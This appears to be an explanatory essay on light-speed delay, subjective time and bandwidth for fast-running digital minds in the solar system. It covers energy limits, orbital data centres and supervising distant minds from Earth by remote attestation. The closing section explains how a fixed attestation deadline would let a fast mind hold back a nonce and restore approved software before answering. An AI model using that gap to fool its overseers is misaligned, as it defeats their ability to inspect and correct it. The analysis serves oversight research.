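# Light-speed delay and subjective time for fast-running digital minds far from Earth

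## How long does a signal from Earth take in a fast mind's own time?

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computing hardware. It may be an AI system or an emulation, which is software that reproduces the workings of a particular human brain closely enough to think as that person would. The term does not assume that such a mind is conscious. In *Digital People FAQ*, Karnofsky treats emulated people as a hypothetical technology, though he would bet that it will arrive eventually, and notes that they could run at different speeds, like other software.

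Better hardware can speed up a digital mind's thinking but not its communication with Earth, because no signal can travel faster than light, which covers 299,792 kilometres in a second. A mind on Mars that thought a thousand times faster than a human would do between about four days and a month of thinking while it waited for Earth to answer a question. At a million times human speed, the wait would be between about 12 and 85 years. Anyone on Earth who wanted to inspect such a mind, correct it or switch it off would have to work with that delay.

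Two writers stated the problem early. In 2011 Jacob Cannell described it as a slowing of light. To a mind running a million times faster than a human, light would travel only about 300 metres in each second the mind experienced, so he expected societies of such minds to drift apart. Henson came to the problem through the space-settlement movement, in which he had been active since the 1970s. He had long doubted that a mind spread over a large volume of computing hardware could stay "of one mind", and in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* he extended that doubt to whole cultures of sped-up people. Several of his figures are wrong, as the arithmetic later in this section shows.

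### Speedup and subjective time

The speedup (s) is how many times faster than a human a digital mind thinks. Subjective time is clock time multiplied by s. At s = 1,000, the mind does a year's thinking in under nine hours of clock time, and at s = 1,000,000, it does so in about 32 seconds.

None of this has to do with the time dilation of relativity, in which clocks disagree because they move relative to one another or sit at different depths in a gravitational field. Within the solar system those effects are tiny. Mars moves around the Sun at about 24 kilometres per second, according to NASA's *Mars Fact Sheet*, and a clock moving at that speed loses roughly a tenth of a second a year. A fast mind's clock on Mars would agree with a clock on Earth to within a second a year. The mind would simply do more between one tick and the next. (The direction differs too: the travelling twin of the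 textbook paradox lives through less time than the one who stays at home, while a sped-up mind gets through more.)

Strictly defined, clock time is proper time, the time that an ideal clock travelling with the mind would show. All observers agree on that figure, however they are moving. The Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen also uses proper time in a working paper, *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2023), to show that relativity does not stop a pain from having an objective length.

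Mogensen's main concern limits what "subjective time" can mean. Multiplying clock time by s gives an amount of thinking, but not how long a wait feels, if the mind feels anything. In the published version of the paper, Mogensen (2025) separates judged duration, which is a belief about how much time has passed, from felt duration, which is the experience of how fast time passes. He points out that an emulation running at its usual speed would surely feel time passing neither quickly nor slowly. So it may be quite wrong to describe a fast mind as experiencing decades of staring at a frozen world.

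Mogensen then doubts that felt duration matters to how well a life goes. He considers two theories of what makes time feel longer or shorter. The cognitivist theory ties felt duration to the speed of a person's thoughts relative to outside events, which would explain why people in car accidents report that everything slowed down. The other theory holds that experience comes in separate frames, so a second containing more frames feels longer. He finds both theories plausible, but sees no reason why a pain of fixed intensity should be worse merely because the person's other thoughts are faster or because the pain is made up of more frames.

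Mogensen acknowledges a strong intuition on the other side. Suppose someone records every neural event in a woman's life and later runs the recording as a simulation, once in under an hour and once over several decades. She has the same experiences in the same order both times, and she could never tell from the inside which run she was in. Many people conclude that both lives must be equally good, so clock time cannot be what counts. Mogensen replies that even if the two lives are equally good, felt duration need not be the reason, because some deeper feature that the two runs share could explain it.

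*The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis in bioethics, answers Mogensen by accepting the cognitivist theory and disputing the intuition he draws from it. The thesis argues that when people imagine thinking faster, they picture a few thoughts hurrying past an observer who stays the same. But if every mental process speeds up, including perception, the observer speeds up too. More then happens to that subject in each second, and it matters because it matters to her. The thesis concedes that a principle behind this is hard to find, and Mogensen admits that he cannot rule out a better theory of felt duration than the two he examines. The question is open, and it bears on whether a long wait would harm a digital mind, or whether a year of its life should count as a thousand. It doesn't affect what the mind could get done in the meantime, such as designing forty machines between a question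 and its answer.

One of Mogensen's doubts affects the arithmetic. He warns that amounts of thinking may have no natural unit, and that comparing very different minds may be like asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe. This hardly matters for an emulation, since the hardware performs the same computation s times as fast. For an AI system that works nothing like a brain, s can only be a rough ratio of the time a competent person needs for a piece of work to the time the system needs. That ratio will vary between tasks, perhaps greatly. The speedups below are therefore exact for emulations and order-of-magnitude estimates for everything else.

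### The distances

Flight controllers at the European Space Agency call the time a signal takes to reach a spacecraft the one-way light time, and the time for a signal to go out and a reply to come back the two-way light time (*Spacecraft event time vs. Earth receive time*). The plainer terms are one-way delay and round-trip delay. When the Curiosity rover landed on Mars in 2012, controllers learned of each event more than 13 minutes after it happened. A mind at s = 1,000 beside the rover would have had nine days to think in that time.

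The Moon is about 384,400 kilometres away on average, so a signal from Earth takes 1.3 seconds to reach it. The delay to a planet varies more because the planet and Earth both orbit the Sun. Arlot's *The Distances from the Planets to the Earth* lists the nearest and farthest distance of each planet, as computed at the Paris Observatory. Mars ranges from 55.65 million to 399.58 million kilometres away, which gives a one-way delay of 3.1 to 22.2 minutes. Earth and Mars return to the same alignment about every 780 days, so a supervisor on Earth would see the delay rise and fall over a little more than two years. Neptune is so far away that Earth's motion makes little difference, and its one-way delay stays between 4.0 and 4.3 hours.

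Other sources give similar distances. NASA puts Mars between 55.7 and 401.3 million kilometres away, and its *Saturn Fact Sheet* and *Neptune Fact Sheet* give 1,195.5 to 1,658.5 million for Saturn and 4,305.9 to 4,687.3 million for Neptune. *How Far Away is Jupiter?* gives 588 to 968 million for Jupiter. All of these are within half a minute of Arlot's figures in one-way light travel time. Even differences this small would be noticeable to a fast mind. The two maximum distances for Mars differ by less than six light-seconds, but at s = 1,000,000 that difference adds more than four months of thinking time to the round trip.

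The delays to Mars given in NASA's *Space Communications*, an introduction for the general public, need correcting. The page lists them as about four minutes at closest approach and 24 minutes at the greatest distance. It also gives those distances as 35 million and 250 million miles, and the speed of light as 186,000 miles per second. Dividing the distances by that speed gives delays of 3.1 and 22.4 minutes. The page does not explain the extra time.

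Voyager 1, which left Earth in September 1977, is a convenient outer marker because it is the most distant object people have built. BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *NASA's Voyager 1 probe is about to reach a distance* (2026) predicted that it would be exactly one light-day away, almost 25.9 billion kilometres, at 10:16:07 UTC on 18 November 2026. Gohd (2026) reported the milestone that day in *1 light-day from Earth!*. A command to Voyager 1 now takes a full day to arrive, and an acknowledgement takes another day to return. Voyager 2, which is nearer, will not reach the same distance until November 2035 (EarthSky, 2026).

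### The formula and the table

Let d be the distance from Earth and c the speed of light. The one-way delay is d/c and the round-trip delay is 2d/c. The subjective delay is the round-trip delay in the mind's own time:

subjective delay = s × 2d/c

The table below applies the formula to Arlot's distances, plus those of the Moon and Voyager 1. The last three columns show round-trip delays in subjective time.

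| Place | Distance (million km) | One-way delay | s = 10 | s = 1,000 | s = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon (average) | 0.384 | 1.3 s | 26 s | 43 min | 30 days |
| Mars | 55.65–399.58 | 3.1–22.2 min | 1.0–7.4 h | 4.3–30.9 days | 11.8–84.5 years |
| Jupiter | 592–966 | 33–54 min | 11–18 h | 46–75 days | 125–204 years |
| Saturn | 1,204–1,652 | 67–92 min | 22–31 h | 93–128 days | 255–349 years |
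| Neptune | 4,311–4,685 | 4.0–4.3 h | 3.3–3.6 days | 333–362 days | 911–990 years |
| Voyager 1 (November 2026) | 25,900 | 24 h | 20 days | 5.5 years | 5,500 years |

In the row for Mars, the greatest distance is 399.58 million kilometres, which light travelling at 299,792 kilometres per second covers in 1,333 seconds, or 22.2 minutes. The round trip takes twice as long, 2,666 seconds, or about 44 minutes. Multiplying that by the mind's speedup gives 7.4 hours of its own time at 10 times, 30.9 days at 1,000 times and 84.5 years at 1,000,000 times. At closest approach the round trip takes 371 seconds, which becomes 1.0 hour, 4.3 days and 11.8 years at the same speedups.

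A speedup of 10 changes rather little. A mind on the Moon would wait half a minute for a reply from Earth, and one near Neptune would wait half a week, which is similar to doing business by post. At a speedup of 1,000, a mind on the Moon could still have something like an email exchange with Earth, while one near Neptune would wait about a year for each reply. At a million, only a mind on the Moon would get a reply within a month. The wait would be more than a century at every planet in the table except Mars, and about 950 years near Neptune.

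These figures are minimums, because the formula assumes that Earth answers at once and that the signal travels directly. In practice, spacecraft have to wait for an antenna. NASA describes engineers scheduling ground stations around the times when missions pass overhead, and the Perseverance rover sends its data through orbiters around Mars. A wait of a few minutes, trivial to a person, lasts several days for a mind at s = 1,000.

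The formula also assumes that the mind runs at a constant speed. If its speed changes during the wait, s is the average over that period. A mind that pauses itself until the answer arrives has a subjective delay of zero, though it misses whatever any neighbours that keep running do in the meantime.

### Correcting Henson's figures

Henson assumes a millionfold speedup and gives four round-trip delays in subjective time. His figure for a computer on the far side of Earth's orbit is 2,169 years. Earth's orbit is about 299 million kilometres across, so a signal needs 998 seconds to cross it and 1,996 seconds for the round trip. At a millionfold speedup, that is about 63 subjective years, so Henson's figure is too large by a factor of about 34. A delay of 2,169 subjective years would require the computer to be more than twice as far from Earth as Neptune is.

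His two months for the Moon should be about one month, as in the table. His three days for a message to the other side of the Earth and back should be about a day and a half. That distance equals one full circuit of the planet, which he estimates would take light 2/15 of a second, and a million times that is 37 hours. Both figures are twice what they should be, as if he had allowed for the return leg twice. His fourth figure, 20 million years for a spacecraft ten light-years away, is correct.

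The first of these mistakes matters to Henson's argument. He wrote that two thousand years "seems a long response time for a single polity", and took this as a reason to think that nobody would surround a star with computing hardware. Sixty-three years is a long time to wait for a reply, but a single person can live through it, and human institutions have lasted far longer. His argument is therefore much weaker at a millionfold speedup than he made it look. It is stronger at higher speeds. Henson mentions that the limit on speedup might be a hundred times higher, and at that rate a round trip across Earth's orbit would take some 6,300 subjective years.

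Another of his calculations, which is sound, gives the greatest distance at which two minds could talk as people do on the telephone, with a round trip of no more than two subjective seconds. That distance is c × (2 seconds) / (2s). At human speed it is 300,000 kilometres, a little less than the distance to the Moon. At s = 1,000 it is 300 kilometres, and at s = 1,000,000 it is 300 metres. Minds at the highest of these speeds could converse across a large building, but not between Earth and any orbit.

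### Bandwidth in subjective time

Delay is how long a message takes to arrive, and bandwidth is how much data a link carries per second. A fast mind does s seconds of thinking in each clock second, so its subjective bandwidth shrinks by the same factor s that lengthens its subjective delay. A link that carries B bits per clock second carries B/s bits per subjective second.

Over a link of 100 megabits per second, about as fast as an ordinary home connection, a mind at s = 1,000 receives 100 kilobits per subjective second, which is enough for voice but not for good video. A mind at s = 1,000,000 receives 100 bits, or about a dozen characters of plain text, which is slower than most people read. A one-gigabyte file takes 80 seconds of clock time to arrive, which is 22 hours for the first mind and two and a half years for the second, on top of the delay before the first bit arrives.

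The same problem affects signals sent to Earth. Suppose a mind records its reasoning at reading speed, about 200 bits per subjective second. At human speed, even a very low-bandwidth radio link could carry the whole record. At s = 1,000,000, one mind would produce 200 megabits per second of clock time, and a thousand such minds would produce 200 gigabits. Unless the link's capacity grows with the speedup, people on Earth will see a smaller and smaller share of the minds' reasoning.

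Engineers can improve bandwidth, however, unlike the delay. According to NASA, bandwidth depends on the distance, the size of the antennas or optical terminals, and the power available at either end. The Apollo missions sent grainy black-and-white pictures from the Moon, and NASA planned a laser link for its Artemis II mission that would carry high-definition video from lunar orbit. More transmitters and bigger receivers would also increase the bandwidth of a link to Mars or Neptune, though they would cost more. A distant mind could also keep its own copy of whatever it expected to need, so it would rarely have to request a book from Earth. It could not store news in advance, or a decision that someone on Earth had yet to make.

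### The view from Earth

A person waiting on Earth would not notice this slowdown. A signal takes between 6 and 44 minutes to travel to Mars and back, whether the mind there runs at human speed or a million times faster. The person would get an answer sooner from a faster mind. A question that takes a human expert on Mars a full day to think through would take a mind at s = 1,000 about a minute and a half, and the reply would reach Earth within the hour.

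This advantage applies only when Earth asks the question. When the distant mind asks and people on Earth take a time t to reply, the mind waits s × (2d/c + t) in its own time. For a mind on the Moon at s = 1,000, the signal's round trip accounts for 43 minutes of the wait. An official who spends an eight-hour working day on the answer adds 333 days, whatever the distance. When Mars is farthest from Earth, the official still adds about eleven times as much as the signal does, and the two are about equal only near Neptune. For a mind anywhere in the inner solar system, a faster official would therefore shorten the wait more than a shorter distance would.

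## How fast could minds run far from the Sun, and would fast minds go there?

No digital mind has yet run at a thousand times human speed, let alone a million. Both speeds seem physically possible, but they would be hard to sustain far from the Sun, where power is scarce. Several writers have also argued that minds fast enough to suffer from light-speed delay would stay near home.

### Where the thousandfold and millionfold figures come from

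The simplest argument is a comparison of clock rates. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compares a neuron's peak firing rate, about 200 times a second, with a modern microprocessor's two billion cycles a second, which is ten million times faster. Henson started from the same 200 hertz in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* and reached his millionfold speedup by assuming a 200-megahertz chip, which he did not consider fast.

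Clock rate is a poor guide to how fast a mind would run unless we also know how many cycles a thought takes. The main processor of NASA's Perseverance rover also runs at up to 200 megahertz, but it does not think a million times faster than a person.

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) describes a future society of brain emulations, or "ems". The chapter *Scales* considers two possible limits on an emulation's speed. The first is how fast signals travel. Nerve fibres carry them at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, and circuit boards at about half the speed of light, which is between one million and 300 million times faster. The second is the time needed to compute whether a neuron fires. A real neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, and the fastest circuits switch about ten billion times faster than that. If a program needed 10,000 of these switching steps per firing,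 the emulation would run about a million times faster than a brain.

*How smart could a superintelligence get?* (If Anyone Builds It), an online companion to a book on AI risk, gives a more cautious illustration. It allows 1,000 sequential transistor operations for every neural spike and gets a speedup of 10,000. That is fewer steps than Hanson allows, but it assumes much slower transistors.

Hanson argues that high speeds would be affordable as well as possible, because the cost of running an em rises only in proportion to its speed, up to at least a million times human speed. Cost scales this way because the brain works in parallel. A slow emulation could give each processor a million neurons to update in turn, while a fast one could give each processor a single neuron. The fast version needs a million times as many processors for a millionth of the time, so a subjective year costs about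 the same. This stops working once the work can't be divided any further, and Hanson calls that point the "top cheap" speed. He expects ems in an em economy to typically run at a thousand times human speed, and his millionfold figure depends on cheap energy and cooling.

### What today's AI models show

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* showed the leading models in autumn 2026 producing roughly 50 to 140 tokens per second. Specialized hardware is much faster. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, reports up to 750 tokens per second for a large OpenAI model on Cerebras chips, and NVIDIA reports 3,431 for Gemma 4, a mid-sized model, on its Groq 3 LPX system. The highest figure comes from Taalas, which builds a model's parameters directly into a chip. Bajic's *The path to ubiquitous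 AI* reports 17,000 tokens per second for each user of a small Llama model, with some loss of quality.

The table compares these rates with ordinary speech, taken as 150 words a minute or about 3.3 tokens per second.

| System | Tokens per second | Multiple of human speech |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models, ordinary service | 50–140 | 15–42 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras | up to 750 | 225 |
| Gemma 4 31B on Groq 3 LPX | 3,431 | 1,000 |
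| Llama 3.1 8B on a Taalas chip | 17,000 | 5,000 |

The last column should not be read as a speedup. Many models write long chains of reasoning before they answer. At its highest setting, Claude Opus 5.5 took more than ten minutes to begin its answer in Artificial Analysis's tests, though it then wrote at 94 tokens per second. The fastest systems in the table also run smaller and weaker models. And a job usually involves waiting for something else, such as a program or an experiment, to finish.

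Whole tasks are a better guide. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes AI agents as typically several times faster than human experts on the software tasks they complete. This is partly because agents write quickly, but METR attributes much of it to their taking fewer actions, since they often get code right in one attempt and have less to look up. By that measure, s is still in single digits on such tasks.

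Other tasks give very different ratios. In a discussion of the 2024 essay *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, its author noted that computers multiply numbers at least ten billion times faster than people but wrote text only about 20 times faster. The essay explains the gap. A model of that time passed each token through about 200 sequential matrix multiplications, and each had to take about 100 microseconds to use a graphics chip efficiently. That came to 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens per second, despite the chip's much higher clock speed.

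Engineers have since broken that limit. NVIDIA's system splits each multiplication among many chips and plans every transfer between them to the clock cycle, which brings the time per token down to 0.3 milliseconds. Hanson's argument relies on this kind of parallelism and faces the same main obstacle, which is that the chips have to combine their results. NVIDIA notes that this can take more time than dividing the work saves.

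An engineer who replied to the essay thought that a million times brain speed was possible with 2024 manufacturing, if every connection in a network had its own multiplier. He estimated that a model the size of GPT-3.5 would need about 310,000 times the silicon in one top graphics chip. He also conceded that nobody would build it, because slower hardware shared among many users is more profitable. That is a serious objection to Hanson's proportional costs, at least for current AI. Taalas is some evidence against the objection, since Bajic says its chip is faster and cheaper and uses less power. A thousandfold speedup therefore looks like a reasonable extrapolation from existing machines, but a millionfold one does not yet, because even a million times the speed of speech would require 200 times Taalas's rate.

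### Signal time and waste heat

Light-speed delay also operates inside a mind. Sandberg, in *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, a blog analysis of planet-sized computers, compares the time a signal takes to cross a system with the time one of its parts takes for a processing step. In the human brain the ratio of the two is between 0.1 and 10, and in a microprocessor it is about 0.3. A system that has to keep the ratio below one, so that its parts stay in step, has a maximum radius of

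R = ct/2

where t is the time for one step. Neurons fire at up to about 100 hertz in Sandberg's account, so t is 10 milliseconds for a brain and 10/s milliseconds for an emulation. The greatest radius is then 1.5 kilometres at s = 1,000 and 1.5 metres at s = 1,000,000. A millionfold mind would have to fit in a small room. A computer the size of the Earth could manage only about 25 steps a second.

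Fitting so much computation into a room creates a problem with heat, since practically all the power that a computer uses ends up as heat. A sphere produces heat in proportion to its volume but radiates it in proportion to its surface. If it produces P watts per cubic metre and its surface is at temperature T, the largest radius at which radiation alone can cool it is

R = 3σT⁴/P

where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. Sandberg takes T as 3,600 kelvin, about the most that solid matter can stand. A sphere with the power density of a brain could then have a radius of two kilometres, and one with that of a computer processor 29 centimetres. At 300 kelvin, a more realistic temperature for electronics, the same formula gives 10 centimetres and about a hundredth of a millimetre. A fast computer in space therefore has to pump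 its heat out to large radiators. The pipes take up room, which pushes the processors apart and lengthens the signal delays.

Computers can be larger if they run more slowly. Sandberg considers reversible computing, a design that avoids erasing information and so wastes less energy the more slowly it runs. Cutting the speed to 3 per cent cuts the heat by a factor of 1,000. The largest sphere that can cool itself then grows from 470 metres in radius to 470 kilometres. Each part runs at a thirtieth of its former speed, but the sphere has room for a billion times as many parts, so the whole system does about 30 million times more computing. Anyone who wanted the most thinking, and did not care how soon it finished, would build something large and slow. Sandberg expects any planet-sized computer either to run slowly in this way or to be mostly storage.

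### Power and distance from the Sun

Radiators work at least as well far from the Sun as they do near Earth, but solar panels produce much less power because sunlight weakens with the square of the distance. Neptune is about 30 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, so it receives about 1/900 as much sunlight per square metre. The areas below are for panels that face the Sun and turn 30 per cent of the sunlight they receive into electricity.

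| Place | Sunlight compared with Earth | Panel area for 1 megawatt | Side of a square that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near Earth | 1 | 2,450 m² | 50 m |
| Mars | 1/2.3 | 5,700 m² | 75 m |
| Jupiter | 1/27 | 66,000 m² | 260 m |
| Saturn | 1/92 | 225,000 m² | 470 m |
| Neptune | 1/900 | 2.2 million m² | 1.5 km |

By comparison, a two-sided radiator at 300 kelvin needs only about 1,100 square metres to get rid of a megawatt. Near Neptune, collecting power from sunlight would be much harder than getting rid of heat.

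The number of minds a megawatt would support is very uncertain. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates that a brain does about as much computing on 20 watts as Nvidia's H100 chip does on 700. On H100s, a mind at s = 1,000 would draw 700 kilowatts, and one at s = 1,000,000 would draw 700 megawatts, which would require about 1,500 square kilometres of panels near Neptune. Henson assumed hardware a thousand times more efficient than the brain. On that hardware, a mind at s = 1,000,000 would draw 20 kilowatts, 35,000 times less than on H100s, and its panels would cover the area of six football pitches. Newer chips have already narrowed the gap, but nobody knows how much of it engineers can close.

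A nuclear reactor produces as much power near Neptune as near Earth. At 30 per cent efficiency, it would use a little over a kilogram of uranium-235 a year for each megawatt of electricity, so even the 700-megawatt mind would need less than a tonne a year. The machinery is the difficulty, because the reactor and computer together would have to shed more than three megawatts of heat for every megawatt of electricity, and somebody would have to deliver the parts or make them there. The reactors flown in space so far have produced a few kilowatts at most.

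In the cold of the outer solar system, a computer could use less energy to erase each bit, but running colder would also limit its speed. Under Landauer's principle, erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy proportional to temperature, so a computer at 50 kelvin could erase a bit with a sixth of the energy it would need at 300 kelvin. But a radiator at 50 kelvin gives off about 1,300 times less heat than the same radiator at 300 kelvin, so the computer could erase only 1/216 as many bits per second.

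Reactors therefore make a speedup of a thousand plausible near Neptune for minds that can pay for it. No sizeable population there could reach a speedup of a million unless hardware came close to Henson's assumption.

### How close fast minds must be to talk

Henson's limit for a telephone-like conversation, 300 metres at a millionfold speedup, depends on his choice of two subjective seconds for the round trip. For minds that will tolerate a round trip of τ subjective seconds, the greatest distance is

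r = cτ/2s

Hanson's limit is 15 kilometres for ems at s = 1,000, which corresponds to a τ of 0.1 seconds. He wants the delay to be shorter than a person's reaction time so that meetings in virtual reality feel normal. At any given speed, Hanson's distance is a twentieth of Henson's.

| Speedup | Shared virtual room (τ = 0.1 s) | Telephone call (τ = 2 s) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,500 km | 30,000 km |
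| 1,000 | 15 km | 300 km |
| 1,000,000 | 15 m | 300 m |

Henson then calculated how many people could live within his limit. He pictured a hollow sphere 300 metres across, covered by a single layer of computers, each a 10-centimetre cube running one mind. The sphere would hold about 28 million minds. Every tenfold increase in speed shrinks its diameter tenfold and its population a hundredfold, so at ten million times human speed only about 280,000 minds could live together.

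At 20 kilowatts each, the 28 million minds would use more than 500 gigawatts, roughly the average electricity consumption of the United States. Henson therefore put the sphere at the bottom of the ocean, where one litre of water per second could cool each mind. In space, the same community would need around 600 square kilometres of radiators.

### The argument that fast minds would stay at home

Henson concluded that fast minds would gather in small, dense settlements of this kind and would never build a computer even as large as the Moon. Cannell argued more generally that the faster a civilisation thinks, the more it gives up by waiting for a spacecraft to arrive, so each increase in speed makes investing in better computers at home more attractive. He thought this might explain why astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations.

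Hanson reaches a similar view through economics. Moving goods across a city would seem very slow to an em at s = 1,000, and he expects this to encourage local production and "hugely" discourage space travel. A seven-month flight to Mars would last nearly 600 subjective years for that em. Hanson expects ems to become too inflexible to compete after a few subjective centuries, so one that stayed awake for the trip would be past its working life when it landed.

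Growth matters even more in his scenario, because the em economy doubles every few weeks. Even if it doubled only once a month, money invested at home would grow 128-fold during those seven months, and the Mars project would have to beat that return.

### Replies

The simplest reply is that a mind can pause for a voyage, as it can while waiting for a message. Hanson's ems can change speed by moving to different hardware, and a paused em would arrive on Mars no older than when it left. It would be out of date compared with those who stayed behind, but this would matter little if it planned to live among the other passengers.

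Others doubt that faster thought brings impatience. One reader of Henson's essay, Ralph Woodin, objected that how slow the world seems to a mind does not determine what the mind will do, and that its patience could be increased to match. How far ahead a mind plans may depend more on how long it expects to last than on how much it thinks in a day. A mind that expected to live for a million subjective years could spare 600 of them for a voyage. Another reader suggested that such a mind would fill the time with other projects.

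These replies weaken Henson's and Cannell's arguments but not Hanson's economic argument, since a patient investor also prefers money that doubles every month. But growth that fast cannot last long on one planet. Humanity uses roughly 20 terawatts of power, and the sunlight reaching Earth carries about 174,000 terawatts. If power use doubled along with the economy, it would reach that limit after 13 doublings, or just over a year. Efficiency gains would postpone the limit, but eventually the best remaining investments would be off Earth. Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two of clock time before something else replaces it.

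Sandberg makes a different objection, that a civilisation need not run as fast as its members. Fast groups can belong to larger groups that communicate more slowly, and these can belong to still larger and slower ones. The universe may then change at a convenient pace for the civilisation as a whole, even if it seems frozen to the individuals in it. Human institutions already work a little like this. A government can fund a probe that will arrive after all its current ministers have left office.

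Tim Freeman, another of Henson's readers, raised the objection that matters most for supervision. Even if nearly every community stayed at home, a single one that sent out offshoots would eventually fill space with computers, because those offshoots would send out their own. He expected the result to be "a bunch of squabbling fiefdoms". Hanson and Henson may well be right about where most fast minds would live, but a few exceptions would be enough to create a distant population, and the exceptions would probably be those who cared least about staying in touch. Somebody might also send minds far from the Sun, whether or not they wanted to go. Companies are already putting AI hardware into orbit.

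### Computing off Earth in late 2026

The computing hardware in orbit is still small. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (May 2026) describes Starcloud-1, a 60-kilogram test satellite launched in 2025 with one H100, and a Chinese constellation of 12 working satellites that has run Alibaba's language model Qwen3. At the start of October, Barrett's *Could AI data centers run in space?* (2026) reported that Google had sent its own AI chips into orbit for a first test.

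The plans are much bigger. On 25 November the US government authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, according to Digital Journal's *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites* (2026). A week later, Wall's *The heart of Starmind* (2026) described the Nvidia computing platform meant for SpaceX's planned Starmind satellites. Google has booked a heavy rocket from Blue Origin for its own project, Suncatcher, according to Jewett's *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin* (2026).

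Whether any of this makes commercial sense depends mainly on launch costs. Forethought put them at about $1,500 per kilogram in May and estimated that an orbital data centre would cost about as much as one on the ground if they fell to $100 per kilogram. In its model, a gigawatt of computing over five years would then cost $35.0 billion in orbit and $37.6 billion on an ordinary power grid. At $250 per kilogram, the orbital cost is $48.2 billion.

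Reaching $100 would mean flying each of SpaceX's Starship rockets about ten times. In May, SpaceX had not yet recovered the upper stage, the part that reaches orbit. On 14 November, it caught one after an orbital flight for the first time (Jewett 2026, *SpaceX Catches Starship In Landing After Orbital Flight for First Time*). That removes one of the main doubts, but SpaceX still has to show that the heat shield can survive repeated flights without expensive repairs.

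Forethought expected orbital data centres to remain a negligible share of the world's computing before 2030 but thought they might account for much of the new construction in the decade after. Its slow scenario has about four gigawatts launched during 2031, while its fast one has up to 100 gigawatts in operation by the end of 2030. Both assume that no transformative AI arrives in the meantime. Digital minds at s = 1,000 would violate that assumption, though they would still have to wait for factories and test flights.

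Cooling is the main point of dispute. Tokos (2026), in *Orbital data centers' feasibility gap is a governance risk*, doubts that large data centres in space are feasible and cites an estimate that one would need 2.15 million square feet of radiators. That is about 200,000 square metres, enough to shed about 180 megawatts of heat at 300 kelvin if both sides radiate. Tokos does not give the data centre's power consumption, so the figure shows little. Forethought puts cooling at 2 to 5 per cent of the total cost, but its radiators would be at least 13 times better for their weight than those on the International Space Station, and nobody has flown such radiators at that scale.

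Supervising a mind in low orbit from Earth would hardly differ from supervising one on the ground. A signal takes less than two milliseconds to reach a satellite 550 kilometres overhead, and the round trip would last about four subjective seconds at s = 1,000 and about an hour at s = 1,000,000. Computing farther out has barely begun. In 2025 the Florida company Lonestar sent a small data-storage unit to the Moon on a lander that came down on its side.

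Repairs would be a much bigger problem at the outer planets than in Earth orbit. Forethought assumes that 9 per cent of chips fail each year and that nobody replaces them, which leaves an orbital data centre with 62 per cent of its computing power after five years. Its operator can launch a replacement from Earth, but Voyager 2 took 12 years to reach Neptune. A computer that lost chips at the same rate on a trip that long would arrive with about a third of them working. Chips might last longer if they were switched off during the trip, but a population that meant to stay would have to learn to make its own chips.

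## What can Earth learn from a distant computer's report on itself?

A supervisor who cannot visit a computer has to judge it by what it transmits. Ordinary messages are poor evidence, because people who alter the computer's software can make it send whatever they choose. Remote attestation, a cryptographic report of the hardware and software a computer is running, is better evidence. It works over any distance, but the report gets older on the way, and a fast mind can do a great deal before anyone on Earth reads it.

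### How remote attestation works

The usual reference is *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published it as an informational document rather than a formal standard. In its terms, the attester is the computer being examined, the verifier judges the attester's report, and the relying party uses the verdict to decide, for example, whether to let the computer onto a network. If people on Earth supervised distant minds directly, the verifier and the relying party would both be on Earth.

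In the factory, the computer acquires a secret signing key, and the manufacturer vouches for the matching public key. The secret key is stored in hardware that ordinary software cannot read. When the computer starts up, code in read-only memory measures the next piece of software before running it. The measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short string of digits that would almost certainly differ if even one bit of the software had changed. That piece of software then measures the one after it, and so on up to the operating system and the programs it runs.

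To check the computer, the verifier sends it a nonce, an unpredictable random number. The protected hardware signs the nonce together with the measurements, and the computer sends the signed package back. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) calls this package a "quote." The verifier checks the signature and the nonce and compares the measurements with a list of expected values.

A signature alone would prove much less, because it shows only which key made the record. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that keeps a signed log of its actions. If someone secretly swapped the model behind the agent, the log's signature could still be valid. Attestation ties the key to hardware that measures the software. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a verifier could use it to confirm that a particular model, in a particular protected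 configuration, produced a given answer. Cloud companies already sell the necessary hardware but have yet to build it into their AI services. *Beyond Training* estimates that they could do so within two or three years if the law required it.

### What distance does to freshness

A signature is as valid after 12 minutes in transit as after 12 milliseconds, but the longer delay makes the report less fresh, meaning less recent when someone relies on it. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that a computer's state might change immediately after it produces a report, so a verifier can only try to keep the report's age within limits it accepts.

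Suppose that Mars is 12 light-minutes away and that the mind there runs at s = 1,000.

| Event | Clock time | Mind's own time since the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Earth sends a nonce | 0 min | – |
| The computer on Mars measures its software and signs | 12 min | 0 |
| The report reaches Earth | 24 min | 8.3 days |
| An order based on the report reaches Mars | 36 min | 16.7 days |

Even if Earth decides instantly, as the table assumes, the mind on the computer has had more than two subjective weeks to think between the measurement and the order's arrival. At s = 1,000,000, the report is 23 subjective years old when it reaches Earth, and the order arrives 46 subjective years after the measurement.

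Birkholz and colleagues describe three ways to establish how old a report is. With a nonce, the verifier counts from the moment it sent the number, so it can be sure only that the computer signed the report within the last 24 minutes. Many protocols add a time limit. For example, one in *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (2026) treats an answer as fresh only if the nonce matches and the answer arrives before a deadline. For Mars, the deadline would have to change with the planet's distance from Earth. A fixed deadline that allowed for the greatest distance would give the computer 38 spare minutes at closest approach. At s = 1,000, that is nearly 27 subjective days, which is long enough to hold back the nonce and restore the approved software before answering.

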